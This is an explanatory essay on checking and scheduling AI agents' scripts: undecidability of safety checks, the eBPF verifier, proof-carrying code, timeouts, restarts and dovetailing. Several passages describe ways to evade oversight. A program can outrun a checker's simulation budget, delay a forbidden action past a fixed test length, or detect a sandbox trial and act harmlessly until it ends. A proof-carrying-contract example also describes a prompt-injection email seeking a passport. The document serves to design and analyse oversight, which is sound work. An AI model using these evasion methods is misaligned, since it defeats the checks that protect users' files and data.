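- One flipped a coin, and another went by the program's length.

With a budget of 1,024 steps, the half-budget checker simulates 512 steps of the program d, finds nothing wrong and permits d at step 513. At step 515, d performs the forbidden action. The checker that searches the text makes the opposite mistake. It finds the forbidden instruction in d's code and refuses d, and because of that refusal d never uses the instruction. The coin-flipping checker could be wrong every time only because d could reproduce the coin's result. If d couldn't predict the coin, the checker would be right about half the time.

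The test illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often a checker would fail in practice. To use this attack, an agent would need the checker's code or a good imitation of it, and enough time and memory in the sandbox to run it. If the checker is a large language model, a script with sixty seconds on one processor couldn't run it. But the script might not need to if the attacker can find code in advance that the model misjudges. Such code seems to arise rarely by accident, judging by the experiment with random programs mentioned earlier.

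The theorem also means that, in the worst case, an always-correct check is not much faster than running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action. Unlike the check, the sandbox run produces the program's result.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes a similar trade-off. No algorithm can certify that a highly expressive AI behaves safely if the algorithm must be infallible, complete and fast enough to be practical. This holds even for finite machines if the method must cover machines of every finite size. For a check that protects the user's files, it is usually best to give up completeness, which means rejecting some safe programs.

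### Accepting only some of the safe programs

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Let P be the set of permitted programs, O the set of programs it is obliged to accept, and A the set it actually accepts. It does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The gatekeeper accepts every program it has to accept and none that are forbidden. Pérez-Acle calls such a set A of accepted programs a separator. The gatekeeper needs a decidable separator if it must always reach a verdict, but a confirmable one is enough if it may leave some programs waiting forever.

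For example, the operator of an agent that summarizes tables could approve only the operations for reading a table, going through its rows once and writing a summary to the working folder. The check reads a script's text and accepts the script only if it consists entirely of these operations. It accepts every script the job requires and none that deletes the user's files. It would also reject a script that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and deletes files only if it finds one, which is probably harmless but isn't required for the job.

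If the gatekeeper had to accept *every* permitted program, O would equal P and the only possible separator would be P itself. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment requires this. Hamlen and colleagues had already shown that a pre-run check can accept every permitted program and reject all others only if P is decidable.

The number of good programs a simple check rejects depends on the programs and the rule. Pérez-Acle measured this on complete collections of abstract programs with three to five states, which are small enough to classify exactly. The simple checks never accepted a program that broke the rule, but they rejected many that obeyed it.

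| Rule | The simple check accepts a program only if | Good programs rejected, three states | Good programs rejected, five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | The action appears nowhere in it | 28.1% | 52.7% |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | It publishes nothing | 64.7% | 89.1% |
| Always answer eventually | It contains no loops | 0% | 0% |

The last row would look very different for ordinary software, where most loops end. In the first two rows, the share of rejected programs grew with program size, which suggests that checks this crude would do worse on larger programs.

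More thorough checks can do much better. Pérez-Acle also tested all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small programming language. His methods looked for simple facts in the program text and for runs that stopped or returned to an earlier state. They determined whether the program obeyed the rule against the forbidden action in 98.2% of cases, with no errors. Such short programs can't do much, so a check would probably leave a far larger share of real scripts undecided.

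### The Linux kernel's verifier

The Linux kernel checks eBPF programs this way. These are the small kernel extensions that AgentCgroup uses for its controls, and a mistake in one could crash the whole machine. Before loading an eBPF program, the kernel's verifier follows the paths the program could take and tracks the values each variable could have. It rejects the program if it can't establish that every path uses memory correctly and ends.

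The verifier also rejects a program if it has examined a million instructions without finishing its check. This limit can exclude a harmless program that would run in a few milliseconds. For example, suppose a loop contains 20 instructions and repeats 100,000 times. If the verifier has to examine each pass separately, it would need to examine two million instructions, so it rejects the program.

A small change in the code can change the verifier's conclusion. The Linux news site LWN describes a loop over an array of 100 items. If the loop variable starts at a known value, the verifier examines the loop body again for each value of the variable. If the starting value is unknown, the variable is still unknown after the program adds one to it. The verifier finds the same state as on the previous pass, so it concludes that the loop is infinite.

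Programmers can avoid this rejection with a macro called `bpf_repeat`, which lets the kernel end the loop if it runs too long. The verifier then needs to examine the loop body only once. Similarly, `cond_break` marks a place where the kernel may break out of a loop. According to LWN, it has no effect on a well-behaved program.

These constructs originally relied on a limit of about 8.4 million passes, which Alexei Starovoitov, one of eBPF's maintainers, called "a random number". The time this limit allows depends on how long each pass takes. In measurements by Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi, an empty loop reached the limit in 3 milliseconds. If each pass took a microsecond, the loop could run for more than eight seconds, a very long time inside a kernel.

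A 2025 change to the Linux kernel added a timed version of the loop construct. A loop starts with an allowance of 65,535 passes. When it has used them, the kernel checks the time and renews the allowance unless 250 milliseconds have passed. If they have, the kernel ends the loop, and any later loop in the program that uses the same construct ends immediately. The timed version first worked only on x86 processors, and the *s390/bpf* patch later added it for IBM mainframes.

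The new limit is approximate. If each pass takes 10 microseconds, the loop runs for about 0.66 seconds before the kernel first checks the time. The developers acknowledge that complex loops can exceed 250 milliseconds. They leave a limit on the whole program's running time to a future mechanism for cancelling programs.

With these constructs, the verifier still proves before the run that the program uses memory safely, but no longer has to prove that every loop ends. The same arrangement would suit an agent's scripts. A pre-run check could restrict what a script may do, and a budget could make sure it stops.

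### Programs that arrive with a proof

The eBPF verifier has to work out by itself why a program is safe. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, the program's author sends a proof of safety with the program, and the recipient only has to check it.

Suppose the recipient requires that a program never read beyond the end of a list of 100 items, numbered from 0 to 99. The recipient's software finds each place where the program reads item i and derives a statement to be proved, that i is always between 0 and 99 there. The program's author supplies a proof of each statement, and a small program checks the proof step by step. If somebody later changes the program, the software derives the statements from the new code, and the checker accepts the old proof only if it still proves them. The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the author or how the program was delivered.

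An author could prove in a similar way that a program stops. If the number search tries every candidate from 1 to a million, it must stop because the number of remaining candidates falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero. Without an upper limit, the author would need a proof that a suitable number exists, and nobody has proved that a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture exists.

Pérez-Acle classifies proof-carrying code as a confirmable separator. The gatekeeper accepts exactly the programs that come with a valid proof, so it rejects infinitely many safe ones, including the program that searches for its own certificate. In practice, the more common problem is probably that a program is safe but its author can't find the proof.

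Ciliberto and colleagues' proof-carrying contracts for agents avoid some of this difficulty because each proof covers a single tool call instead of a whole program. In their travel example, the agent may only book hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book an unrated hotel that pays its company a commission. The agent can't prove that the booking respects the contract, so the call doesn't run. It then requests a rating, but the hotel gets a 5, so the agent still can't book it.

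Later, the agent reads a malicious email with instructions to send the customer's passport to a false address. The contract allows only the consulate to receive it, so the agent can't prove that this call is allowed either. The system blocks both calls without having to detect the conflict of interest or recognize the email as an attack. Each time, the agent receives an error message and can try something else, as a programmer does when code doesn't compile.

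### Predicting whether a program will stop

Tools called termination provers search for the proof themselves. They usually look for a quantity that can't fall below zero and decreases by at least one on every pass through a loop, like the number of remaining candidates in the limited search. To prove that a program can run forever, they look for a set of states that it can enter and never has to leave. If they find neither, they return "don't know".

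Nobody has found such a quantity for some short loops. One example starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. The loop repeats these steps until the number reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this loop stops for every starting number.

Language models can predict termination well without constructing a proof, as GPT-5 did in the benchmark by Sultan and colleagues. A model could also suggest the decreasing quantity and leave a small program to verify it. A wrong suggestion would waste some time but wouldn't cause a wrong verdict.

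The competition behind that benchmark, SV-COMP, penalizes wrong answers heavily. A tool earns 2 points for correctly answering that a program stops and loses 32 if the program can in fact run forever. It earns 1 point for correctly answering that a program can run forever and loses 16 if the program always stops. "Don't know" scores zero. If a tool's answer "stops" is right with probability p, its expected score is

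2p − 32(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for the other answer is the same.

The consequences of a prediction depend on how the overseer uses it. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 scripts with a limit of sixty seconds each, and 20 would run forever while the other 980 would finish in time. If the overseer rejected every script predicted to run forever, a predictor that is wrong about 3% of each group would catch about 19 of the endless scripts, saving 19 minutes of machine time, but would also block about 29 scripts that would have finished. For most purposes, it would be better to run all 1,000 and let the time limit stop the endless ones.

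The prediction is more useful when each run takes a long time. With a limit of one day per script, the same predictor would save about 19 days of machine time. The overseer could also return a suspicious script to the agent and ask it to limit the loop. After a false alarm, the agent would then have to revise the script but wouldn't lose the result.

A time limit also bounds the harm from wrongly predicting that a script will stop, but not the harm from wrongly predicting that it won't delete the user's files. An error rate of 3% may be acceptable for deciding which scripts are worth running, but irreplaceable files need either a sound checker, which never misses a possible deletion, or a monitor that blocks the deletion.

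## What does it mean when a program is still running at the deadline?

If the number search is still running at its sixty-second limit, the only information available to the oversight layer is that the search takes longer than sixty seconds. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, meaning that the true value is higher than the recorded one.

An operator who records a timeout as "60 seconds" or "endless loop" is recording something nobody observed. Suppose ten scripts run under a 60-second limit, and eight finish in an average of 10 seconds while two time out. Counting each timeout as 60 seconds gives an overall average of 20 seconds. If the two slow scripts would have needed an hour each, the true average is 728 seconds, and if either would have run forever, there is no average. The median is safer because both timeouts lie above it, however long the scripts would have run.

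In his experiments, Pérez-Acle labels a program only if it stops, returns to an earlier state, or there is other proof of what it will do. If a program reaches the time limit without any of these, he reports it as unresolved.

### Why no cutoff works for every program

For programs of a fixed size, there exists a time limit so long that any program still running after it will never stop. There are only finitely many programs of that size, so the limit is the longest running time among those that stop.

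Any time limit that an algorithm can calculate from a program's size will be too short for some program that eventually stops. In 1962, Tibor Radó posed the problem of finding such a limit for Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take before it stops, starting from a blank tape. If an algorithm could compute BB(n), or an upper bound on it, for every n, it could decide whether any such machine stops by running it for that many steps. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, so none can compute BB(n) or such a bound.

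The first four busy beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fifth is 47,176,870. An ordinary computer can run a machine for that many steps in about a second. The sixth is larger than a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below, so no computer could ever run a machine for that long.

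To find the fifth busy beaver number, Blanchard and colleagues had to determine which of 181,385,789 machines stop. The machines that stop were easy to identify because they all do so within about 47 million steps. But the team had to prove that each of the others never stops.

A short cutoff can also correctly identify which programs in a limited set will never stop. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002) ran every program of up to 84 bits on a simple abstract machine for 100 instructions. They then proved that all programs still running at that point would never stop, which they could not have known from the runs alone.

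### How to prove that a run will never end

The simplest proof is a repeated state, which shows that a deterministic program without outside input will loop forever.

The overseer can detect a repetition while storing only one earlier state at a time. It saves a snapshot after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each replacing the last, and compares every new state with the current snapshot. If a program takes 1,000 steps to set up and then repeats a cycle of 300 steps, the snapshot from step 1,024 falls within the cycle, and the program returns to that state at step 1,324. In general, this method finds the repetition within three times the length of the set-up or the cycle, whichever is longer.

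The comparisons take the most time because each state includes the program's whole memory. Reading 512 MB takes tens of milliseconds, long enough for a processor to execute many millions of instructions. The overseer can compare states much less often, say once every billion steps. A match still proves that the program is looping, and a looping program will still produce a match eventually. The overseer can also compare short fingerprints of the states and check the full states only when the fingerprints match.

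This method would not help with the number search, whose candidate grows on every pass.

A repeated state can also mislead the overseer if the script receives outside input. A script that checks once a second whether a file has arrived may return to the same state a thousand times and then exit normally when the file appears.

The repetition may also come too late to be useful. Skelet #1, one of the machines Blanchard and colleagues studied, runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into an endless loop. At a billion steps per second, those steps would take more than 10^35 years.

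Proving that a program runs forever doesn't always require a repeated state, though. Suppose the bug in the number search makes it accept only numbers that are both even and odd. Each state in which the script is about to test a number and has not yet found one leads to another such state, because the test fails and the script adds one to the candidate. The script doesn't stop in any of these states, so it runs forever.

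Most of Blanchard and colleagues' methods look for a set of states like this. They call these programs "deciders", and each one returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". One technique settled more than 99.87% of the five-state machines that were not simple loops. Thirteen machines that no decider could settle needed individual proofs. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole argument, including a proof of almost 7,000 lines for one machine.

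It may be impossible to determine whether some six-state machines ever stop. One such machine, Antihydra, starts with x = 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even, or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

A probabilistic analysis puts the chance that Antihydra ever stops at about 5 in 10^224,394,395, but nobody can prove that it won't. Blanchard and colleagues caution that such estimates depend on the model behind them. A poor model can predict that a machine is certain to stop when it provably never does.

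### How likely is it that the program will never stop?

An operator usually has to act without proof of whether a script still running at the deadline will ever finish. If there are records of similar scripts, the operator can use them to estimate how likely the script is to run forever.

Let p be the share of scripts that never stop, and let S(T) be the share of the *other* scripts that run for longer than T. At time T, the scripts still running are all the endless ones, a share p of the total, and the slow ones, a share (1 − p)S(T). The probability that a script still running at T will never stop is therefore

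p / (p + (1 − p)S(T)).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 scripts never stop, so p is 0.05. If 1% of the other 950 run past the sixty-second deadline, about 9.5 slow scripts time out along with the 50 endless ones. The probability that a timed-out script is endless is then 50/59.5, or 0.84. If 10% of the others are slow, 95 slow scripts time out and the probability falls to 50/145, or 0.34, so a timeout is more likely to come from a slow script than from an endless one.

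The share of endless scripts matters just as much. If one script in 1,000 never stops and 1% of the others finish after the deadline, the probability that a script still running at the deadline will never stop is only 0.09.

An operator can't work out p and S(T) from a log of timeouts, because the log shows only their combined effect. In the second example, 14.5% of scripts time out, and the log would look the same whether all of them were endless or all were just slow.

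An operator can estimate how many timed-out scripts are slow rather than endless by letting a random sample run longer. If 60 out of 100 finish within a day, about 60% of the timeouts came from slow scripts. The other 40 could be endless or just slower, so at most about 40% of the timed-out scripts are endless.

The probability that the script will finish within the extra time available is more useful for deciding whether to wait. Suppose that 38 of the 95 slow scripts in the second example are still running after ten minutes. Then 57 of the 145 scripts that reached the sixty-second deadline finish in the next nine minutes, so an operator who can wait that long has a 39% chance of getting a result.

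### Do most programs stop quickly or never?

Neither of the two main results about N-bit programs in Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* shows that slow programs are rare in general, although the title suggests it. If they were, S(T) would soon become small for any collection of programs, and operators wouldn't have to measure it.

The first result assumes a computable probability distribution over running times. For any k, Calude and Stay can then calculate a time T after which the probability that the program ever stops is below 2^−k. To prove this, they choose T so that the probabilities of all later times add up to a small enough number. The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. With the one they use as an example, T is roughly k steps plus a constant, however long the program is. Real programs' running times may not follow the assumed distribution,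 and the result applies only to times drawn from it.

The second result doesn't need this assumption. If a program stops after t steps, we can describe t by giving the program and an instruction to count its steps. An N-bit program therefore can't stop at a time that takes much more than N bits to describe. Most numbers above 2^(2N+2c+1), where c is a small constant, take much more than that, so past this threshold the program can stop only at exceptional times, which make up a vanishing share of all times.

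But this result doesn't mean that slow programs are a vanishing share of all *programs*. There are only 2^N programs of N bits, and each stops at most once, so they have at most 2^N stopping times. Those times are a vanishing share of all times even if every one of these programs is extremely slow.

Manin (2009), in *Renormalization and Computation II*, restates the result as a rule for computing a function at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on: if the computation for x has not stopped after c × x² steps, for some constant c, give up and assume it never will. He shows that the argument works for any quantity a program computes, such as its output or the memory it uses, and not just for running time.

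Calude and Stay point out two problems with using their results in practice. First, the threshold depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which a one-bit program tests a famous conjecture, which would make the threshold for that program absurdly low. Second, the threshold grows exponentially with the program's length. In one natural language, the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long, so its threshold has about 2,100 digits.

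*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) proves that, for certain programming languages, every algorithm fails to give the right answer about halting for at least a fixed share of programs, once the programs are long enough. The share depends on the algorithm but is always greater than zero. The result applies to languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language.

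One way to judge whether a program will ever stop is to run it until a cutoff that an algorithm calculates from the program's length, and assume that a program still running at the cutoff will never stop. This method is wrong only about programs that stop after the cutoff. The share of these slow programs doesn't shrink to zero as length increases, no matter how fast the cutoff grows.

The answer differs for other models of computation. Bienvenu and colleagues cite a result for Turing machines whose tape has an end on one side. Most of these machines soon run off the end, so a simple method can correctly predict whether they halt for a share of machines that approaches 100%. Agents' scripts are a different population again, so an operator has to measure how long they run.

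### A test on random programs

Pérez-Acle measured how long a test must run to catch random programs that break a rule. He generated 2.2 million programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not performed a forbidden action by then. This treats the absence of a forbidden action by the deadline as evidence of safety, much as an operator might treat a program's failure to finish by the deadline as evidence of an endless loop.

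Of the programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test caught all the unsafe programs of the shortest length, but the share it missed rose with program length, to 30.2% at the longest. Longer tests missed a much smaller share.

| Length of the test | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | Up to 30.2% at the longest length |
| 16 steps | Up to 2.9% |
| 32 steps | Up to 0.2% |
| 64 steps | Two programs in total |
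| 128 steps or more | None |

At every length, the median unsafe program broke the rule between its second and sixth step, and the slowest took 123 steps. These figures leave out programs that Pérez-Acle could not classify, some of which might break the rule much later.

The results don't show that 128 steps is a safe limit in general. Violations came later in longer programs, and Pérez-Acle proves that every fixed limit misses some programs.

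Random programs also aren't designed to outlast the test, but an attacker's program might be. If an attacker knows that the test lasts 128 steps, they can make the program count to 200 before it performs the forbidden action. A test with ten times as many steps takes ten times as long to run, but the attacker can outlast it by adding one digit to the count.

If *every* dangerous program waits like this, we learn nothing when a program passes the test. In the formula for endless scripts, this corresponds to S(T) = 1, so the probability after the test is still p.

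A program can also wait without any bad intent behind it. Pérez-Acle wrote one that performs the forbidden action if it finds a square number of at least one million. It passes a test of 1,000 steps but fails one of 1,001. He also tested a program that performs the action only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. It passed every test, up to a million steps.

A time limit on the real run makes waiting less useful to an attacker. If the program can run for only sixty seconds, any attack has to happen within that time. A full-length trial in a sealed sandbox would then reveal the attack, if the program behaves the same way in both runs. A program that checks the date or the network could detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it is over.

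### Continue or restart?

After a timeout, the overseer may be able to restart the task instead of giving the current run more time. This wouldn't help the number search, which would test the same candidates in the same order. But restarting can help if chance affects the run, as it does for search programs that make random choices and for agents, whose language models may respond differently each time.

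Restarting works best when running times are heavy-tailed, meaning a few runs take far longer than a typical one. Suppose half of all attempts at a task finish in 10 seconds and the other half take an hour. If the overseer lets every attempt finish, the task takes about half an hour on average. If the overseer restarts any attempt that hasn't finished after 10 seconds, the task takes two attempts on average, or 20 seconds. But if every attempt takes 70 seconds, an overseer who restarts after 60 seconds will never get a result.

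The overseer should restart if a new attempt is more likely to succeed within the remaining budget than the current one. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) show that knowing the time already spent isn't enough to decide this. Two of their examples look the same at the deadline. In the first, every attempt succeeds one step after the deadline, so the overseer should continue. In the second, an attempt either succeeds at its first step or never does, so the overseer should restart.

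To estimate the chance that a new attempt at a slow task will finish in time, the overseer needs records of repeated attempts at the same task, or at least at very similar ones. Records of other tasks can be misleading. Even if 90% of an agent's scripts finish within a minute, a new attempt at a slow task may be less likely to do so because the task itself is hard.

If nothing is known about the running times, the overseer can use a sequence of time limits that Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published in 1993. It begins

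1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each number is the limit for one attempt, in a unit that the overseer chooses. Whenever two attempts of the same length have failed, the next attempt is twice as long. With a unit of 10 seconds, a task that always needs 40 seconds would fail six times, using 80 seconds, and then succeed on the seventh attempt, 120 seconds after the start. If the attempts are independent, the expected total time is at most the expected time under the best fixed limit, multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the latter.

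The guarantee does not hold under a fixed total budget, because the budget may run out before the sequence reaches a long enough attempt. If the total budget in the example were 100 seconds, the overseer would have done better to let the first attempt keep running.

### When does restarting an agent help?

Jain and Vedam tested restarts on a coding agent that tried to fix 19 reported problems in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. They measured the budget in calls to the language model. After each of the agent's actions, a test hidden from the agent checked whether the problem was solved. They ran the agent 194 times across all their experiments.

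In the first experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each made five attempts at seven of the problems, with up to 30 calls per attempt. Jain and Vedam then used recordings of these attempts to calculate what would have happened if the overseer had restarted every unfinished attempt after 16 calls, keeping the total budget at 30 calls.

| | Luna | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one attempt of 30 calls | 82.86% | 68.57% |
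| Success with a restart after 16 calls | 85.14% | 26.29% |
| Change in percentage points | +2.29 | −42.29 |

Luna usually solved a problem early or not at all, while DeepSeek often needed more than 16 calls, so the restart cut off many DeepSeek attempts that were about to succeed. Luna's small gain came from a single problem, where one attempt had failed and the other four had succeeded quickly. On twelve new problems, restarting did not improve results. Across all 19 problems, Luna's success rate was 68.21% with the restart and 68.42% without it.

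Luby's sequence did even worse. Luna succeeded between 46% and 67% of the time, depending on the unit. DeepSeek solved nothing because no attempt in the tested schedules was long enough for it to finish.

Jain and Vedam also checked whether their data justified restarting or continuing on individual problems. They compared the two options at six points during the attempts and recommended one only if its confidence interval lay entirely above the other's. None of the 103 comparisons with an unfinished attempt met this standard. With only five attempts per problem, the intervals were very wide. Under this procedure, an operator would need 90 failures and no successes to establish that the success rate is at most 10%.

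An overseer could also restart only when a monitor predicts that the attempt will fail. Jain and Vedam show that even an accurate monitor may not help. Let c be the probability that the current attempt succeeds if it continues, and r the probability that a new attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. If the monitor catches a share a of the attempts that would fail and wrongly interrupts a share f of those that would succeed, the restarts change the success rate by

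(1 − c) × a × r − c × f × (1 − r).

The first term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that a restart turns into failures. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed, and the monitor correctly identifies 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. With the same monitor, restarts lower the success rate by 5 percentage points if a new attempt never succeeds, but raise it by 35 points if a new attempt succeeds 80% of the time.

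In another experiment, Jain and Vedam gave Luna more time instead. They chose four problems that it had failed to solve in five attempts of 30 calls and made 20 new attempts, allowing 60 calls for each. One attempt succeeded, at call 17, which was within the original limit. The agent's software ended 17 of the attempts because the model had produced three invalid tool requests in a row.

These failures left unused calls, and Jain and Vedam calculated that using those calls for a new attempt would raise the success rate from 5% to 9%. Two attempts of 30 calls each also gave 9%, so interrupting attempts that were still running brought no further benefit.

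## How many programs can be run together when some never stop?

Suppose the agent doesn't know which method will work for the number search, so it writes five scripts, each using a different method. The first script never stops, and the second would find a number after ten seconds. If the oversight layer waits for each script to finish before starting the next, the second script never runs.

A time limit on each script keeps one that never stops from blocking the rest, but it may cut off a script that was about to succeed. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows how easily a program can exceed any fixed cutoff. If a program stops within s steps on some input, a "slow copy" that first wastes s steps computes the same results but never stops within s steps.

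Dovetailing runs programs in interleaved slices without abandoning any of them. It works even for an endless list of programs, as when an overseer tests a script on inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on and treats each input as a separate program. The scheduler must then add programs gradually, because if it tried to run the first step of every program before running any second step, it would never get to the second steps.

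### One step at a time

In round n, the scheduler starts program n and then advances each of programs 1 to n by one step:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    load program n
    for i = 1 to n:
        if program i has not stopped:
            run program i for one step
            if program i has now stopped:
                report i and its output
```

The table gives the global step, counted over all programs, at which each program takes its own first four steps.

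| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Program 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Program 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 18 |
| Program 4 | 10 | 14 | 19 | 25 |

The global steps run along the diagonals of the table. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) compares this to the zigzag path Georg Cantor used to list all pairs of whole numbers. Unlike going row by row or column by column, such a path reaches every cell of a table that is infinite in both directions.

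It is easy to calculate when the scheduler reaches a given cell. Program i takes its first step in round i and one more in each later round, so it takes step t in round i + t − 1. Round n contains n steps, so the i + t − 2 earlier rounds contain

1 + 2 + … + (i + t − 2) = (i + t − 2)(i + t − 1)/2

steps. Program i is the ith to move in its round, so its step t is global step

(i + t − 2)(i + t − 1)/2 + i.

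For example, if program 5 stops at its step 100, this happens in round 104. The first 103 rounds take 103 × 104/2 = 5,356 steps, and program 5 runs fifth in each round, so the scheduler detects the stop at global step 5,361. The formula counts the turns of programs that have already stopped, but the scheduler skips those turns, so it may detect the stop sooner.

The formula gives a finite number for every i and t. As Matos notes, the method therefore simulates every step of every machine, either forever or until the machine halts. If any program on the list stops, dovetailing will eventually detect it, even if all the others run forever.

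For a short, fixed list, the scheduler can run one step of each program in turn. With N programs, step t of any program runs by global step N × t, so the second of the agent's five scripts would find its number within fifty seconds. With two programs, each runs at half speed, so the first to finish takes at most twice as long as the faster one would alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide, notes that this factor of two is often small compared with the difference between a good and a bad choice of algorithm.

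### Equal slices or weighted shares

Giving programs equal time slices requires a lot of computation when one of them needs many steps. While program 3 takes a million steps, nearly a million other programs start and take steps of their own. The total number of steps grows roughly with the square of a program's running time.

The alternative is to give each program a fixed share of the time. The idea goes back to Leonid Levin, who proposed a search of this kind in 1973. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple version by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second one of the steps that remain, and so on:

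1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 5, …

The scheduler gives program i a fraction 2^−i of all steps. If the program stops after t steps of its own, the scheduler reaches that point within 2^i × t + 2^(i−1) total steps.

| Program that stops | Total steps with equal slices | Total steps with weighted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Program 5, at its step 100 | 5,361 | About 3,200 |
| Program 20, at its step 100 | 7,041 | About 105 million |
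| Program 3, at its step 1,000,000 | About 5 × 10^11 | About 8 million |

A slow program near the top of the list finishes much sooner with weighted shares than with equal slices, but a quick one further down finishes much later. At a billion steps per second, program 3 would take more than eight minutes with equal slices and eight milliseconds with weighted shares.

In Levin's search, a program's share depends on its length instead of its position. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^−l, and the code is chosen so that the shares add up to no more than 1. The search covers every possible program and checks each output, since most programs that stop don't solve the problem. Up to a constant factor, it is as fast as the best program for the problem, even if nobody knows that program. But if that program has 100 characters, or 800 bits, the factor is 2^800, a number with 241 digits. *Algorithmic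 Information Theory* concludes that the method isn't applicable in this form.

An overseer with only a few scripts can choose more sensible shares. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives each program time in proportion to its assumed probability of solving the problem. If the agent is fairly confident in one of its five scripts, that script could get 60% of the time and the others 10% each. A program with a fixed share f reaches its step t after about t/f steps in total, so the favored script would take at most about 1.7 times as long as it would alone, and each of the others at most ten times as long.

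Both schedules are special cases of a scheduler in *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (2019), which gives each program's next segment of work a score and always runs the segment with the lowest score. Scoring step t of program i as i + t produces equal slices, while scoring it as 2^i × t produces approximately the weighted shares.

### Restarting with doubled limits

A dovetailing scheduler has to keep the state of every paused program. With equal slices, more than 1,400 programs are in progress after a million steps. If each uses 512 MB, they need about 700 GB.

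Weighted schedules start far fewer programs. *Zooming Cautiously* (2019) describes one that works in blocks and has started only 1 + ⌊log₂ j⌋ programs after j blocks, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 20 programs after a million blocks, but the state of every unfinished program must still stay in memory.

The scheduler can avoid storing paused programs by restarting them. It runs each program from the beginning for a limited time and discards its state before starting the next, so only one program is in memory at any time. If no program has produced the result by the end of the list, the scheduler goes through the list again with a higher limit.

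Raising the limit by one step per pass would waste a lot of work. If pass n runs programs 1 to n for n steps each, program 5 reaches step 100 in pass 100, after 328,850 steps in total. If the limit instead doubles each pass, one program runs for one step, then two programs for two steps, then four for four, and so on. Program 5 then reaches step 100 after 6,073 steps in total, not much more than the 5,361 that ordinary dovetailing takes.

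Hutter notes that for processes with fixed shares, restarting with doubled limits increases the time by a factor of at most 4. To see why, suppose the interleaved schedule needs τ steps in total to reach the result. The passes have lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each process gets its usual share of each pass. The first pass of length τ or more reaches the result, and it is shorter than 2τ. All the earlier passes together are shorter than this one, so the total is less than 4τ.

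The actual factor depends on how close the last unsuccessful limit came to the running time. Suppose pass m runs program i for 2^(m−i) steps, and program 3 needs a million steps. It gets 524,288 steps in pass 22, which isn't enough, and can have up to 1,048,576 in pass 23. By the time it stops, all the programs together have run for about 15.7 million steps, roughly twice as many as with the interleaved schedule. If program 3 needed 1,048,577 steps, one more than pass 23 allows, the total would be about 30.4 million, or 3.6 times as many as with the interleaved schedule.

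These figures include only execution steps. If a script has to install software for two minutes before it can begin, every restart repeats the installation. *Optimal Schedules for Parallelizing Anytime Algorithms* (2011) gives the example of a searching robot, which can pause where it is more easily than it can return to its starting position. Restarting also relies on a program doing the same thing each time. If the program makes random choices or reads changing data from a network, a longer run may not repeat what the shorter one did.

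### What a million steps establish

Dovetailing must be able to continue forever to find every program that stops. With a budget of 1,000,000 steps, it completes 1,413 rounds with equal slices, which take 998,991 steps. By then, program i has run for 1,414 − i steps, unless it stopped earlier. The remaining 1,009 steps go to round 1,414, where each of the first 1,009 programs runs for one more step.

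| Steps each program has had | Equal slices | Weighted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1,414 | 500,000 |
| Program 10 | 1,405 | 977 |
| Program 20 | 1,395 | 1 |
| Program 1,000 | 415 | 0 |

At this point, the overseer has three kinds of information about the list:

- Some programs have stopped. For each of these, the overseer has the output and the exact number of steps.
- The other programs that started have not stopped within the steps they received. For program 1 this means 1,414 steps, but for program 1,413 it means a single step.
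- Programs from 1,414 onward have not started, so the run provides no information about them.

It would therefore be wrong to report that "none of the 1,413 programs stops" or that they "all ran for about a thousand steps". An accurate report includes the number of steps each program ran. It would also be wrong to report that the programs that stopped are the fastest on the list, because program 5,000 might stop at its first step.

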